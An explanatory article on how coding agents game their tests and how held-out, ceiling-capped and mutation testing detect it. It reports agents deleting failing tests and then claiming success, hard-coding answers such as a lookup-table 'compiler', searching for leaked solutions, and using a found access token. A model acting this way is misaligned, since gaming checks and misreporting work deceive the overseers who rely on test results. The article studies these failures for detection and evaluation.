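# Mutation testing, metamorphic testing and property-based testing as checks on coding agents that game their tests

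## How a coding agent can pass its tests without doing the task

Software engineers use mutation testing, metamorphic testing and property-based testing to check programs and their tests. These methods are relevant to coding agents, which can pass their tests without doing the task. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results, until it stops or runs out of time. The people who train and rank coding agents mostly test the agents' code instead of reading it, because there is far too much to read.

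A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. A test suite is a set of tests that a program has to pass as a whole. Developers use test suites to compare models and to provide reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In both uses the tests stand in for the task, but an agent can pass them without doing the task. This is called test-gaming, whether or not the agent intends it.

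Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, leap years are those divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The suite's three tests check that the function returns no for 2023, yes for 2024 and no for 1900. Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. In this suite, the oracle is an expected value taken from a calendar. An oracle can also be a rule that all right answers obey, or a reference solution, which is a program people already accept as correct and can compare with the new program by its outputs.

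Here are four programs an agent might hand in.

| Program | Code | Behaviour on other years |
|---|---|---|
| A | `y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)` | right on all of them |
| B | `{2023: False, 2024: True, 1900: False}[y]` | crashes |
| C | `y==2024` | always no, so wrong on 2028 and every other leap year |
| D | `y%4==0 and y%100!=0` | wrong on 2000 and every other multiple of 400 |

All four pass the suite, but some are much worse than others. The years 2001 to 2400 include 97 leap years. C misses 96 of them and still gets 304 of the 400 years right, because most years are not leap years. D is wrong only about 2400. B gives an answer for two of the years and crashes on the rest.

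Adding tests helps, but no practical number of them rules out every wrong program. Consider only the years from 1 to 10,000. Three tests check the answers for three years and leave 9,997 unchecked. Each unchecked answer could be yes or no, so 2^9,997 different behaviours pass the suite, and only one of them is correct. Each further test halves that number. Somebody could test all 10,000 years, but a function of two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is too many to run. This count overstates the problem, because almost all of those behaviours are random patterns that no person or model would write. A useful suite rejects the wrong programs that an agent is likely to write. B, C and D are plausible examples, and each is a false acceptance, a wrong program that passes the check. A correct program that fails the check is a false rejection.

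### Four ways to pass

The bluntest way for an agent to pass is to leave the function broken and delete the test for 1900, rewrite the test's expected value, or edit the script that reports the result. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent was converting a project's integration tests to a new setup. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it and then listed the integration tests as converted, with a green tick. Better tests of the function don't prevent this, because the agent can delete them too, so the test files and reporting script need to be protected from changes by the agent.

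An agent that uses special-casing leaves the tests alone and writes code that recognises particular tested inputs and returns stored answers. Program B does only this, but in practice the special case is more likely to be a branch of a longer program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that was stuck during training. The model had worked out that the tests only called the main function and looked at its return value. It planned to report success at once whenever the input was empty, and its note ends "Let's hack." In *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) describe a model that hard-coded fast paths for the functions it could see in the public tests. Its work then failed the hidden checks. Open attempts to exploit the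 benchmark were rare overall, occurring in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%).

Program C is harder to classify. It returns an answer for every year and contains no table, but its one condition comes from the tests, not from the calendar. An agent can write code like this without intending to deceive, by running the suite, patching whatever failed and stopping when everything passes. Code that is right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere is called overfitted, whatever the cause. B and D are overfitted too, but C differs from them because its logic was shaped by the visible tests.

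Held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which run only on its finished work, can show how much of this goes on. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark, compares scores on visible and held-out tests. Cole and colleagues made a similar comparison in OWE-Bench, applying one scoring rule to the cases that agents could try for themselves and to a hidden set. On the 21 tasks where both were possible, scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden set, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. A 1.3% rate of attempted exploits could explain only a small part of the 18-point gap, so most of it presumably comes from work that fitted the known cases too closely or did not carry over to new ones.

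The last program, D, contains an honest mistake. Its author knew that century years are usually not leap years but forgot, or never knew, that every fourth one is. The test suite makes this error more likely because it tests 1900 but not 2000. Nothing in the code looks suspicious, and a human reviewer in a hurry would probably approve it.

A finished program often doesn't show which of these happened. An agent could write D out of ignorance, or could know the full rule and leave it out because no test required it. Under 2025 guidance on cheating in AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards institute, a result is invalid when the solution violates what the evaluator intended, regardless of the model's intent. This seems right for anyone who has to rely on the code, since D gives the wrong answer for 2000 either way. Instructions can also make it less clear what the task is. In *Causal Evidence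 for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on six frontier models in which agents learned at the start that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Few customers would agree that such an instruction makes passing the tests the task, though one could argue that it does.

Researchers who want to isolate deliberate gaming can use tests that no correct program passes. In ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers, some tasks have one wrong expected value in their tests, and others have an extra check that contradicts an existing one. In the leap-year suite, the first kind of change might set the expected answer for 2023 to yes. Program A would then fail, and an agent could pass only by going against the specification or interfering with the tests. The honest course is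 to report that the tests are wrong. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what models learn when training rewards bad behaviour, uses the benchmark with a prompt that tells the model to do so, and counts every pass as a hack. The study excluded some tasks because the benchmark's edits had broken the test files, for instance so that they no longer compiled. Among the tasks built from real software repositories, this removed 54 of the 348 with a wrong expected value and 66 of the 348 with a contradiction.

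Many published figures for cheating also include agents that look the answer up. NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it was not meant to have and would not have in the real setting. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report for a family of open models, a judge model read 500 passing runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and flagged 24 (4.8%). In eight, the agent had read the expected answer in plain text from the task's own setup files. In another, the agent accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover, then found an access token for GitHub and downloaded the official solution. Judges of this kind miss some cases, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used one on its cybersecurity evaluations, treats the resulting rates as lower bounds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Unlike in the four cases above, the code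 may be perfectly good when an agent looks up the answer. If an agent copied program A from a website, the program would rightly pass any test of leap years.

### How often agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), from the evaluation group METR, reported that models from several developers were exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code or subverting the task setup, while disavowing such strategies when asked. (Reward hacking usually means scoring well by unintended means.) In a METR table that Rogero reprints, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. Later that year, according to NIST's summary, some leading models cheated on ImpossibleBench in a majority of cases. The best current models cheat far less, at least in ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan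 in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%), and the measure covers more than test-gaming. For example, one agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

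The results are more worrying on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models from Chinese labs on 20 difficult tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects, with three runs per task and Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. The sandbox had no network access and no copy of the later fix. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight still searched for the answer in later branches of the repository, in the raw storage of the version-control system or across the whole disk. The two exceptions, a malformed email address in a copyright notice and a missing file-type label, gave the models little reason to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged only once, on a build failure where Gui considers that kind of searching ordinary engineering. The paper records only which kinds of search appeared somewhere in a model's three attempts, so it gives no rate per run,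 and it leaves out the GPT and Qwen models. The agents could read files but not edit them, so the study doesn't show whether they would special-case the tests by writing a program like B.

### What the three methods grade

Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, usually a fault, and counts how many copies fail the tests. Metamorphic testing runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks the outputs against each other, which works even when nobody knows the right output for any of the inputs. Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks each output against a rule that every correct output must satisfy.

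Mutation testing measures how good the tests are, while metamorphic and property-based testing check the program itself. Program D is program A with one condition removed, which is the kind of copy mutation testing produces, and it passes all three leap-year tests, so those tests are too weak. That is useful to know before an agent starts work, but to check the function the agent then hands in, somebody still has to write the missing test, such as one for the year 2000, and run it. Metamorphic and property-based testing check that function directly, but they can only catch errors that break a rule somebody thought of, on the inputs they tried.

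## What tests kept hidden from the agent reveal

Held-out tests are the simplest defence against test-gaming. For the leap-year function, a single held-out test for the year 2000 would reject all three wrong programs, because B crashes and C and D both return no. A test for 2028 would reject B and C but accept D. Almost any unseen input exposes stored answers, but an honest mistake like the one in D shows up only if the held-out tests include the right case. Mutation, metamorphic and property-based testing all take effort that could go into writing more held-out tests, so they are worth using only if they do better than those extra tests would.

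### Overfitting before language models

Researchers measured this kind of overfitting about a decade ago, in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a program that fails some of its tests and changes it until every test passes. GenProg, one of the most studied tools, uses an evolutionary search. It creates many versions of the program by making random edits at statements that run during failing tests, either deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program. It then keeps and recombines the versions that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. GenProg can overfit but can't intend to cheat, because it has no information about the task beyond the tests and the faulty code.

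For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. Each of the six assignments had a model answer of 13 to 24 lines and two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment text. The researchers built the other mostly with an automatic tool, choosing inputs that exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. They used two automatic repair tools, GenProg and the simpler TrpAutoRepair, which tries random single edits. The tools repaired programs against the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the second suite on the results. With either tool, the median repaired program passed 75% of the held-out tests (the means were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair). Each held-out suite had only 6 to 10 tests, so a typical repaired program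 failed about two.

Repairs overfitted less when the tools were given more of the instructor's tests. But when a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to break something than to fix it. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and did not differ significantly from the tools' on the held-out tests. While working, the students saw only how many tests their programs passed, not the tests themselves.

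A student's function for the median of three numbers failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it using the six tests of the generated suite. In only one of those tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, is the second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the median. GenProg's version contained the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". It passes all six tests but gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It gets two of the six possible orderings of three different numbers wrong, while the student's program got only one wrong. With a different random seed, GenProg found a repair that works for every ordering. Both repairs pass the same six tests, so those tests alone can't show which one is correct.

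The results on large programs were worse. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined GenProg's reported success on 55 of 105 defects in real C software. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs gave the right outputs even on the tests used to accept them, because the scripts that ran those tests were flawed. In libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without signalling an error, and ignored its output. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was a PHP program running on the repaired copy of PHP, so a repair that made PHP crash could count as a pass.

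That left 18 defects with at least one repair that really passed, and GenProg had correct repairs for two of them. Of the 110 repairs that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. Some repairs to libtiff removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code. Qi and colleagues also built a tool that only removes functionality. It found passing repairs for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg on both counts.

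To see whether stronger tests would help GenProg, they fixed the scripts, added a test to expose each wrong repair, and ran it again. GenProg produced 13 new repairs, all wrong, and after they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports similarly that, for 224 bugs, automatically generated extra tests changed the repairs but did not correct the wrong ones. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that work out a repair by analysing what the program means, so random search was not the only problem. Stronger tests can stop a tool from passing with a wrong program, but the tool may still be unable to write a correct one.

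### SpecBench

Coding agents also receive a written description of the task, so they have much more information than GenProg had. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents still tailor their code to the visible tests. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a whole system from a specification and some skeleton code. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

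Each task has a visible suite that tests the features one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. In the database task, for instance, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that the features have to work together, and the reference solution passes both suites. On average a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests. For a program c, the score is the gap between the two pass rates:

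Δ(c) = s_visible(c) − s_hidden(c)

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments, costing about $39,000, with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. All of these models are older than the ones with the low cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. In two of the three set-ups, the program also used the visible scores to choose which version to keep or develop further.

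In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have larger gaps. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. An earlier study in the paper's appendix found a similar pattern when models optimised code for speed. The public measure improved more often than real performance did, and the difference between the two rates grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

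The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grows by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The average gap also grows with size. However, code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to how a given run will turn out. The largest gap on any task under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while some runs on tasks above 25,000 lines had a gap of 100, meaning that they passed every visible test and no hidden one.

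In the most blatant case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The visible tests were short C programs with known outputs. The agent ran them through GCC, a real compiler already on the computer, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" works like leap-year program B on a larger scale. It computes a fingerprint of the input program, looks it up in the table, and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

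Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer program selected the lookup table because it had a higher visible score. Choosing among attempts by visible score can therefore make a cheat the final submission even when the agent cheats only occasionally.

The most common failure looked different. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns a query was using. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query joined employees to departments and grouped the result by a column from the departments table, the grouping code couldn't find that column. Zhao and colleagues say that this agent was not deliberately reward hacking. It had written plausible parts, and no visible test required them to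 work together.

Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by showing the agent tests that combine features. They first added some of these tests, then added others about as difficult as the hidden suite, which stayed the same throughout. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 after the combined tests were added. On the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so the 26-point fall is equivalent to about three tests.

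Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when the agent could already do the work but lacked feedback. When the combinations are hard to get right, richer tests can make matters worse, because the agent has to satisfy more conflicting demands on the same tangled code. This fits the experience with GenProg, which found nothing when given stronger tests, though agents have more room to improve and sometimes built a better database with stronger tests.

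### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They reason that the hidden tests check nothing beyond the specification, so a program that follows it should pass both suites. A gap does show that the program is wrong somewhere, but not that it earned its visible score by gaming, because tests that combine features are harder to pass.

Suppose each feature works in 95% of the situations where a test uses it, and failures are independent. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, and tests of four features together pass 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. Ordinary unreliability therefore produces a gap of 14 points. Debugging widens the gap, because a developer repairs the visible failures and leaves the hidden ones. This may be part of why the students in the C course overfitted without seeing any tests.

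Zhao and colleagues include a useful control, Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers worked against the GCC torture tests, a suite of more than 900 programs, and never used SpecBench's visible tests, yet the compiler also has a gap between its results on SpecBench's visible and hidden tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points | Main failure |
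|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table posing as a C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | doesn't compile anything |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | fails about half of both suites |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | features don't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | accepts invalid programs |

The hidden suite for the compiler task includes 61 tests that require the compiler to reject an invalid program, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The torture tests contain only valid programs, and Claude's C Compiler accepts many invalid ones. These failures explain almost all of its gap, and it passes more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because they think the compiler was fitted to the torture tests at the expense of part of the C language. That may well be true,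 but the compiler can't have been fitted to SpecBench's visible tests, so its 14.5-point gap comes from a difference in what SpecBench's two suites cover.

One could estimate how much of the gap between visible and hidden test scores comes from fitting the visible tests by comparing it with the gap for a similar program whose author saw neither suite. Claude's C Compiler is only a rough comparison, because it is much larger than the agents' compilers and people supervised the work. The autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, so a good deal of it probably remains after allowing for the difference between the suites. The data don't show how much of the remainder comes from shortcuts and how much from lack of skill.

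Zhao and colleagues also sorted the generated programs by how they failed, and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Programs failed much more often because their features didn't work together or because they mishandled edge cases. OWE-Bench showed the same pattern. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how inclined an agent is to cheat. Having a language model read the code may be enough to detect deliberate cheating, since *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added very little to such a judge.

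A small gap can also mislead. Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both suites equally. The real compiler in the table has a smaller gap than Claude's C Compiler but is much worse. Anyone choosing between programs should look at the hidden score first and use the gap to judge how far to trust the visible one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect hidden score only shows that a program passes the cases in the hidden suite.

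### Tests with a ceiling on the honest score

Hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each reported score reveals a little about the answers. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) demonstrated this in *CapBencher* with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they had modified so that no model should score above 50% without luck or leaked information about the answers. They repeatedly blended three language models into one and kept the blends that scored best, using only the overall score and never the results on individual problems. The original models scored between 39.9% and 41.0%, and the final blend scored 56.5%, which is too high to be plausible without leaked information. A hidden test suite therefore gradually loses its value as a hidden check if an agent or its developers can see their scores on it many times.

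The modification that exposed this gives each problem several (L) acceptable answers. The benchmark's creators pick one at random as the expected answer and keep it fixed. A model that solves the problem still has to guess which one they picked, so the best honest score is 1/L on average. A score well above 1/L suggests that the model has had access to the expected answers, directly or through repeated scoring.

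*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* (Lodkaew, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents with CapCode, a framework that builds coding tasks with randomised tests to keep the best honest score below one. For the leap-year function, the instructions might require the program to return yes or no followed by either a or b, with both letters acceptable. A coin toss then sets the letter in each expected value. Program A, with either letter added to its output, will pass about half the tests, while Program B will pass all of them because the expected values have been copied into its table.

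The number of tests matters, because an honest program can be lucky. With n tests and two equally likely letters, the chance that a correct program which ignores the expected letters passes at least k of them is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With three tests, an honest program gets full marks one time in eight, so a perfect score proves little. With 20 tests, it passes 15 or more about 2% of the time and all 20 about once in a million. Ishida and colleagues use this kind of calculation, a one-sided binomial test, to decide when a score is suspicious.

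Unlike ordinary hidden tests, the method can detect cheating even when the agent sees every test, because cheating produces a score above the ceiling. The impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench also detect cheating from scores that are too high, but there an honest agent can't pass the altered tests at all. With a ceiling, a better programmer still scores higher on average, so one set of tests can measure skill and detect cheating. *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* reports that CapCode detected cheating on several datasets and preserved the models' performance ranking. It also introduces CapReward, a training reward that discourages scores above the ceiling, and reports that this reduced cheating.

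A ceiling makes scores noisier. Ishida and colleagues calculate that on GSM8K it raises the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy from about 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points. That hardly matters when two models' scores are far apart, but it makes small differences harder to detect.

A ceiling also doesn't detect honest mistakes. Program D, with a letter added, would pass about as many of the original three leap-year tests as program A, because the ceiling shows only whether the code contains the expected values. It can miss cheating too. An agent that knows about the ceiling could store half the expected answers, deliberately miss the rest, and score exactly what an honest programmer would. Memorised answers can also raise a weak model's score without taking it past the ceiling. For such cases, Ishida and colleagues suggest an additional check by a trusted evaluator with some access to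 the true answers, which must be kept secret from the model's developers.

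## How mutation testing works and what its score measures

Program D passes the leap-year suite because no test covers the year 2000. Mutation testing looks for gaps like this before they let a wrong program pass. It starts with a program that passes the whole suite and a list of rules for changing code, called mutation operators. A tool applies the rules throughout the program, making a separate copy, or mutant, for each change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise it survives.

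Most mutation operators are simple edits. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the system Google uses, which has five mutation operators. They replace arithmetic operators, replace comparisons (for instance > with >=), swap "and" and "or", insert operators such as "not", and remove blocks of statements. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) lists 22 mutation operators for C, including one that replaces one constant with another.

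Other operators imitate mistakes that programmers have made. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, 2026) describes seven operators derived from common bug fixes in Python projects, including one that removes part of a compound condition. In the paper's example, Ansible, a tool for managing computers, used to skip a download when the file was missing, as if a copy were already there. The developers fixed this by adding a second condition to an if-statement, and the operator removes such conditions.

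Here are six mutants that a tool could make from program A, `y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`. The suite checks that the result is no for 2023, yes for 2024 and no for 1900.

| Mutant | Change to program A | Tests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `y%4==0` becomes `y%4!=0` | 2023, 2024 |
| 2 | `and` becomes `or` | 2023, 1900 |
| 3 | `y%100!=0` becomes `y%100==0` | 2024, 1900 |
| 4 | `or` becomes `and` | 2024 |
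| 5 | `y%400==0` becomes `False` | none |
| 6 | `y%400==0` becomes `y%400!=0` | 1900 |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

All six mutants differ from A on some year, so all six count towards the score, which is 5/6, or 83%. That is not unusually low. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.35% for the developers' own tests of utility methods in Apache Commons, a mature collection of Java libraries.

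Mutant 5 behaves exactly like program D. A surviving mutant of a correct program is therefore a wrong program that the suite would accept, and it shows which test is missing. Adding a test that expects yes for 2000 kills mutant 5 and raises the score to 100%.

A score of 100% means only that the tests killed every mutant that was generated, so the choice of operators can matter as much as the score. If the tool could also change constants, it might replace the 4 in program A with 8. That mutant passes all four tests, because 2024 and 2000 are both divisible by 8, but it misses 48 of the 97 leap years between 2001 and 2400. A test for 2028 would kill it.

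### Mutants that no test can kill

Suppose the tool replaces the 400 in program A with 16. The new program still gives the right answer for every year, because the last condition only matters for century years, and a multiple of 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No test can kill this mutant. If the tester counted it with the other six, the improved suite would score 6/7, or 86%, and no further test could raise the score.

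Checking equivalence is easy here because both programs' results repeat the same pattern every 400 years, so comparing them on 400 consecutive years is enough. No procedure can check equivalence for every pair of programs, so computer scientists call the general problem undecidable. Suppose the original program runs some program Q, which needs no input, and then returns 0, while the mutant runs Q and then returns 1. The two are equivalent if Q never finishes, because neither returns anything, and different otherwise. A procedure that could always recognise equivalent mutants could therefore also tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

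The same limit applies to writing the tests. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) considered an automatic method that always produces tests able to kill every non-equivalent mutant. Such a method would also decide whether a mutant is equivalent, because one could run the mutant and the original on those tests and check whether their outputs ever differed. So no such method exists wherever equivalence is undecidable.

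Equivalent mutants are common enough to distort the score. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which they made up between 4% and 39% of all mutants. The share depends on how the tool makes its mutants. In *LLMorpheus* (2024), 20% of the surviving mutants written by a language model were equivalent, compared with 1% of those from a rule-based tool.

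People are slow at recognising equivalent mutants and often wrong. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024) cite one study in which the task took 15 minutes per mutant and another in which 1,230 mutants took six person-months. They also analysed five years of a university game in which some players plant faults in a program and others write tests to catch them. Nearly two-thirds of the players could not identify equivalent mutants accurately. Wrongly calling a mutant equivalent is the worse mistake, because the tester then drops it from the count and never writes the missing test.

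Software can find some equivalent mutants. One method compiles the original program and the mutant with optimisation and compares the compiled code, since two programs that compile to identical code must behave identically. The method is slow and misses equivalent programs that the compiler translates differently. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) used it to find 2,124 equivalent mutants of Java programs in 2,938 hours. Their tool, which looks for simple patterns in the source code, found 8,776 in 325 seconds.

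Shu and colleagues also tried language models as detectors. Without retraining, the best models reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 82% on Java and 75% on C, and retraining raised these scores. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. But no detector can be right about every program, so the denominator of a large program's mutation score is usually somewhat uncertain.

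### What it costs to run

Without any shortcuts, mutation testing takes as long as running the whole test suite once for every mutant. The number of mutants can grow with the square of the program's size, because an operator may replace each use of a variable with every other variable. *Where Does the Budget Go?*, by Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis (2026), uses 1,692 C programs, averaging 36 lines each, that produced 1.76 million mutants, or more than 1,000 per program. Producing the full record of which tests kill which mutants took 8,009 days (about 22 years) of processor time.

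The time also varies a great deal between projects. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) reports that PIT, a tool for Java, took 19 minutes to process 35,297 mutants of the date library Joda-Time, and more than eight and a half hours for 34,960 mutants of Jaxen, a library for searching XML documents.

*Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) sorts the ways of saving time into doing fewer, doing smarter and doing faster. The simplest way to do fewer is to test only a random sample of the mutants. According to the PIT study, earlier work found that testing 10% of the mutants reduced fault detection by 26%, and testing 60% reduced it by 6%.

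One could also train a model to predict which mutants are most useful and keep only the top-ranked ones. Rostami and colleagues found that this tends to select mutants concentrated on a few lines of code. In about half of the small C programs, none of the selected mutants were on the line with the real fault. On larger programs, this method could reveal fewer faults than random selection. When only a few mutants could be selected, they got better results by keeping the model's ranking but taking one mutant from each line before taking a second from any.

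A tool can stop a run early by comparing the values of variables in the original program and the mutant just after the changed code, rather than comparing final outputs. *Fault-Based Testing* calls this weak mutation. It saves test runs, but it counts some mutants as killed even though the difference would have disappeared before the program produced its output. A tool can also save time by testing many mutants in parallel and running only the tests that reach the changed line.

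Google combines several of these shortcuts because its two billion lines of code make a full mutation score infeasible. Its system mutates only newly changed lines that tests cover, makes at most one mutant per line, and shows the developer some of the survivors. At first, developers judged 85% of the mutants they saw unproductive. Some were equivalent, and others could be killed but were not worth a test, such as one that changed a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16. Petrović and colleagues used six years of this feedback to write rules that suppress useless mutants, which raised the productive share from 15% to 89%.

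Mutation testing is easier to run for a coding-agent benchmark, because the benchmark's makers can mutate the reference solution once, before any agent starts work, and the amount of computation doesn't rise with the number of submissions. When they add a test, they only have to run it on the mutants that survived the earlier tests.

### Why the agent's own code is the wrong program to mutate

If the mutants are made from the program that the agent hands in, a program that games its tests can score higher than a correct one. Program B looks up each year in a table, `{2023: False, 2024: True, 1900: False}[y]`. Changing any of the stored answers makes the test for that year fail, and changing one of the years or deleting an entry makes the program crash on a test. The suite kills all these mutants, so B scores 100%, while the correct program A scores 83%.

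The other two wrong programs, C and D, also score higher than A, the only correct one. If the tool reverses the comparison in C, `y==2024`, or replaces it with `False`, a test fails. A test also fails if the tool reverses either comparison in D, replaces either with `False`, or changes the "and" to "or". With these kinds of change, all three wrong programs score 100%.

This is because the score measures how well the tests check the code that is there. Program A contains a rule about multiples of 400 that no test checks, so the tests don't catch a change to it. B, C and D have no such rule. A program therefore scores lower for handling cases that the suite doesn't cover, and an agent could raise the score by removing whatever the tests don't check.

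Adding the test for 2000 makes B fail. But if the agent can see the new test, it can add a fourth entry to the table, and B passes again with a mutation score of 100%. The same problem arises when an agent writes both the program and its tests. It can submit a table with tests for only the entries in that table, and the perfect score doesn't show whether the program or the tests are any good.

The score therefore has to come from a reference solution or a set of wrong solutions, never from the agent's own code alone. Mutants of the reference solution that survive show which mistakes the suite would miss. With a set of wrong solutions, such as B, C and D, the score is the number the suite rejects.

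Even a reference solution can be wrong. *Fault-Based Testing* uses the example of a program that converts line endings between operating systems, which one of the authors used regularly and believed to be correct. A test with mixed line endings should have killed one of the program's mutants but didn't, because the original had a fault that made it fail in the same way. The authors discovered the fault only while preparing the example. They had been comparing each mutant's output with the original's, and a comparison with the expected output would have exposed the fault.

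### The two assumptions behind the method

Real mistakes are often larger than the one-line changes that mutation tools make. The case for using small changes anyway goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) and rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are correct or differ from a correct program only by small changes. The coupling effect is that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will also catch most larger ones.

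Budd and colleagues stated the first assumption precisely and showed what follows from it. Suppose a program P passes every test, and either P or one of its close variants is correct. Suppose also that every variant that behaves differently from P gives a different output on at least one test. P's output on that test is right, so the variant's is wrong. This rules out every variant that behaves differently from P, so P is correct.

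Program B meets two of these conditions, because it passes every test and each of its variants in the mutation example fails at least one. But the correct program is neither B nor a close variant of B, so eliminating the variants doesn't show that B is correct. Budd and colleagues allowed for this case. They concluded that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its author was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. A coding agent that stores answers may be competent and understand the task well, yet its program is just as far from a correct one.

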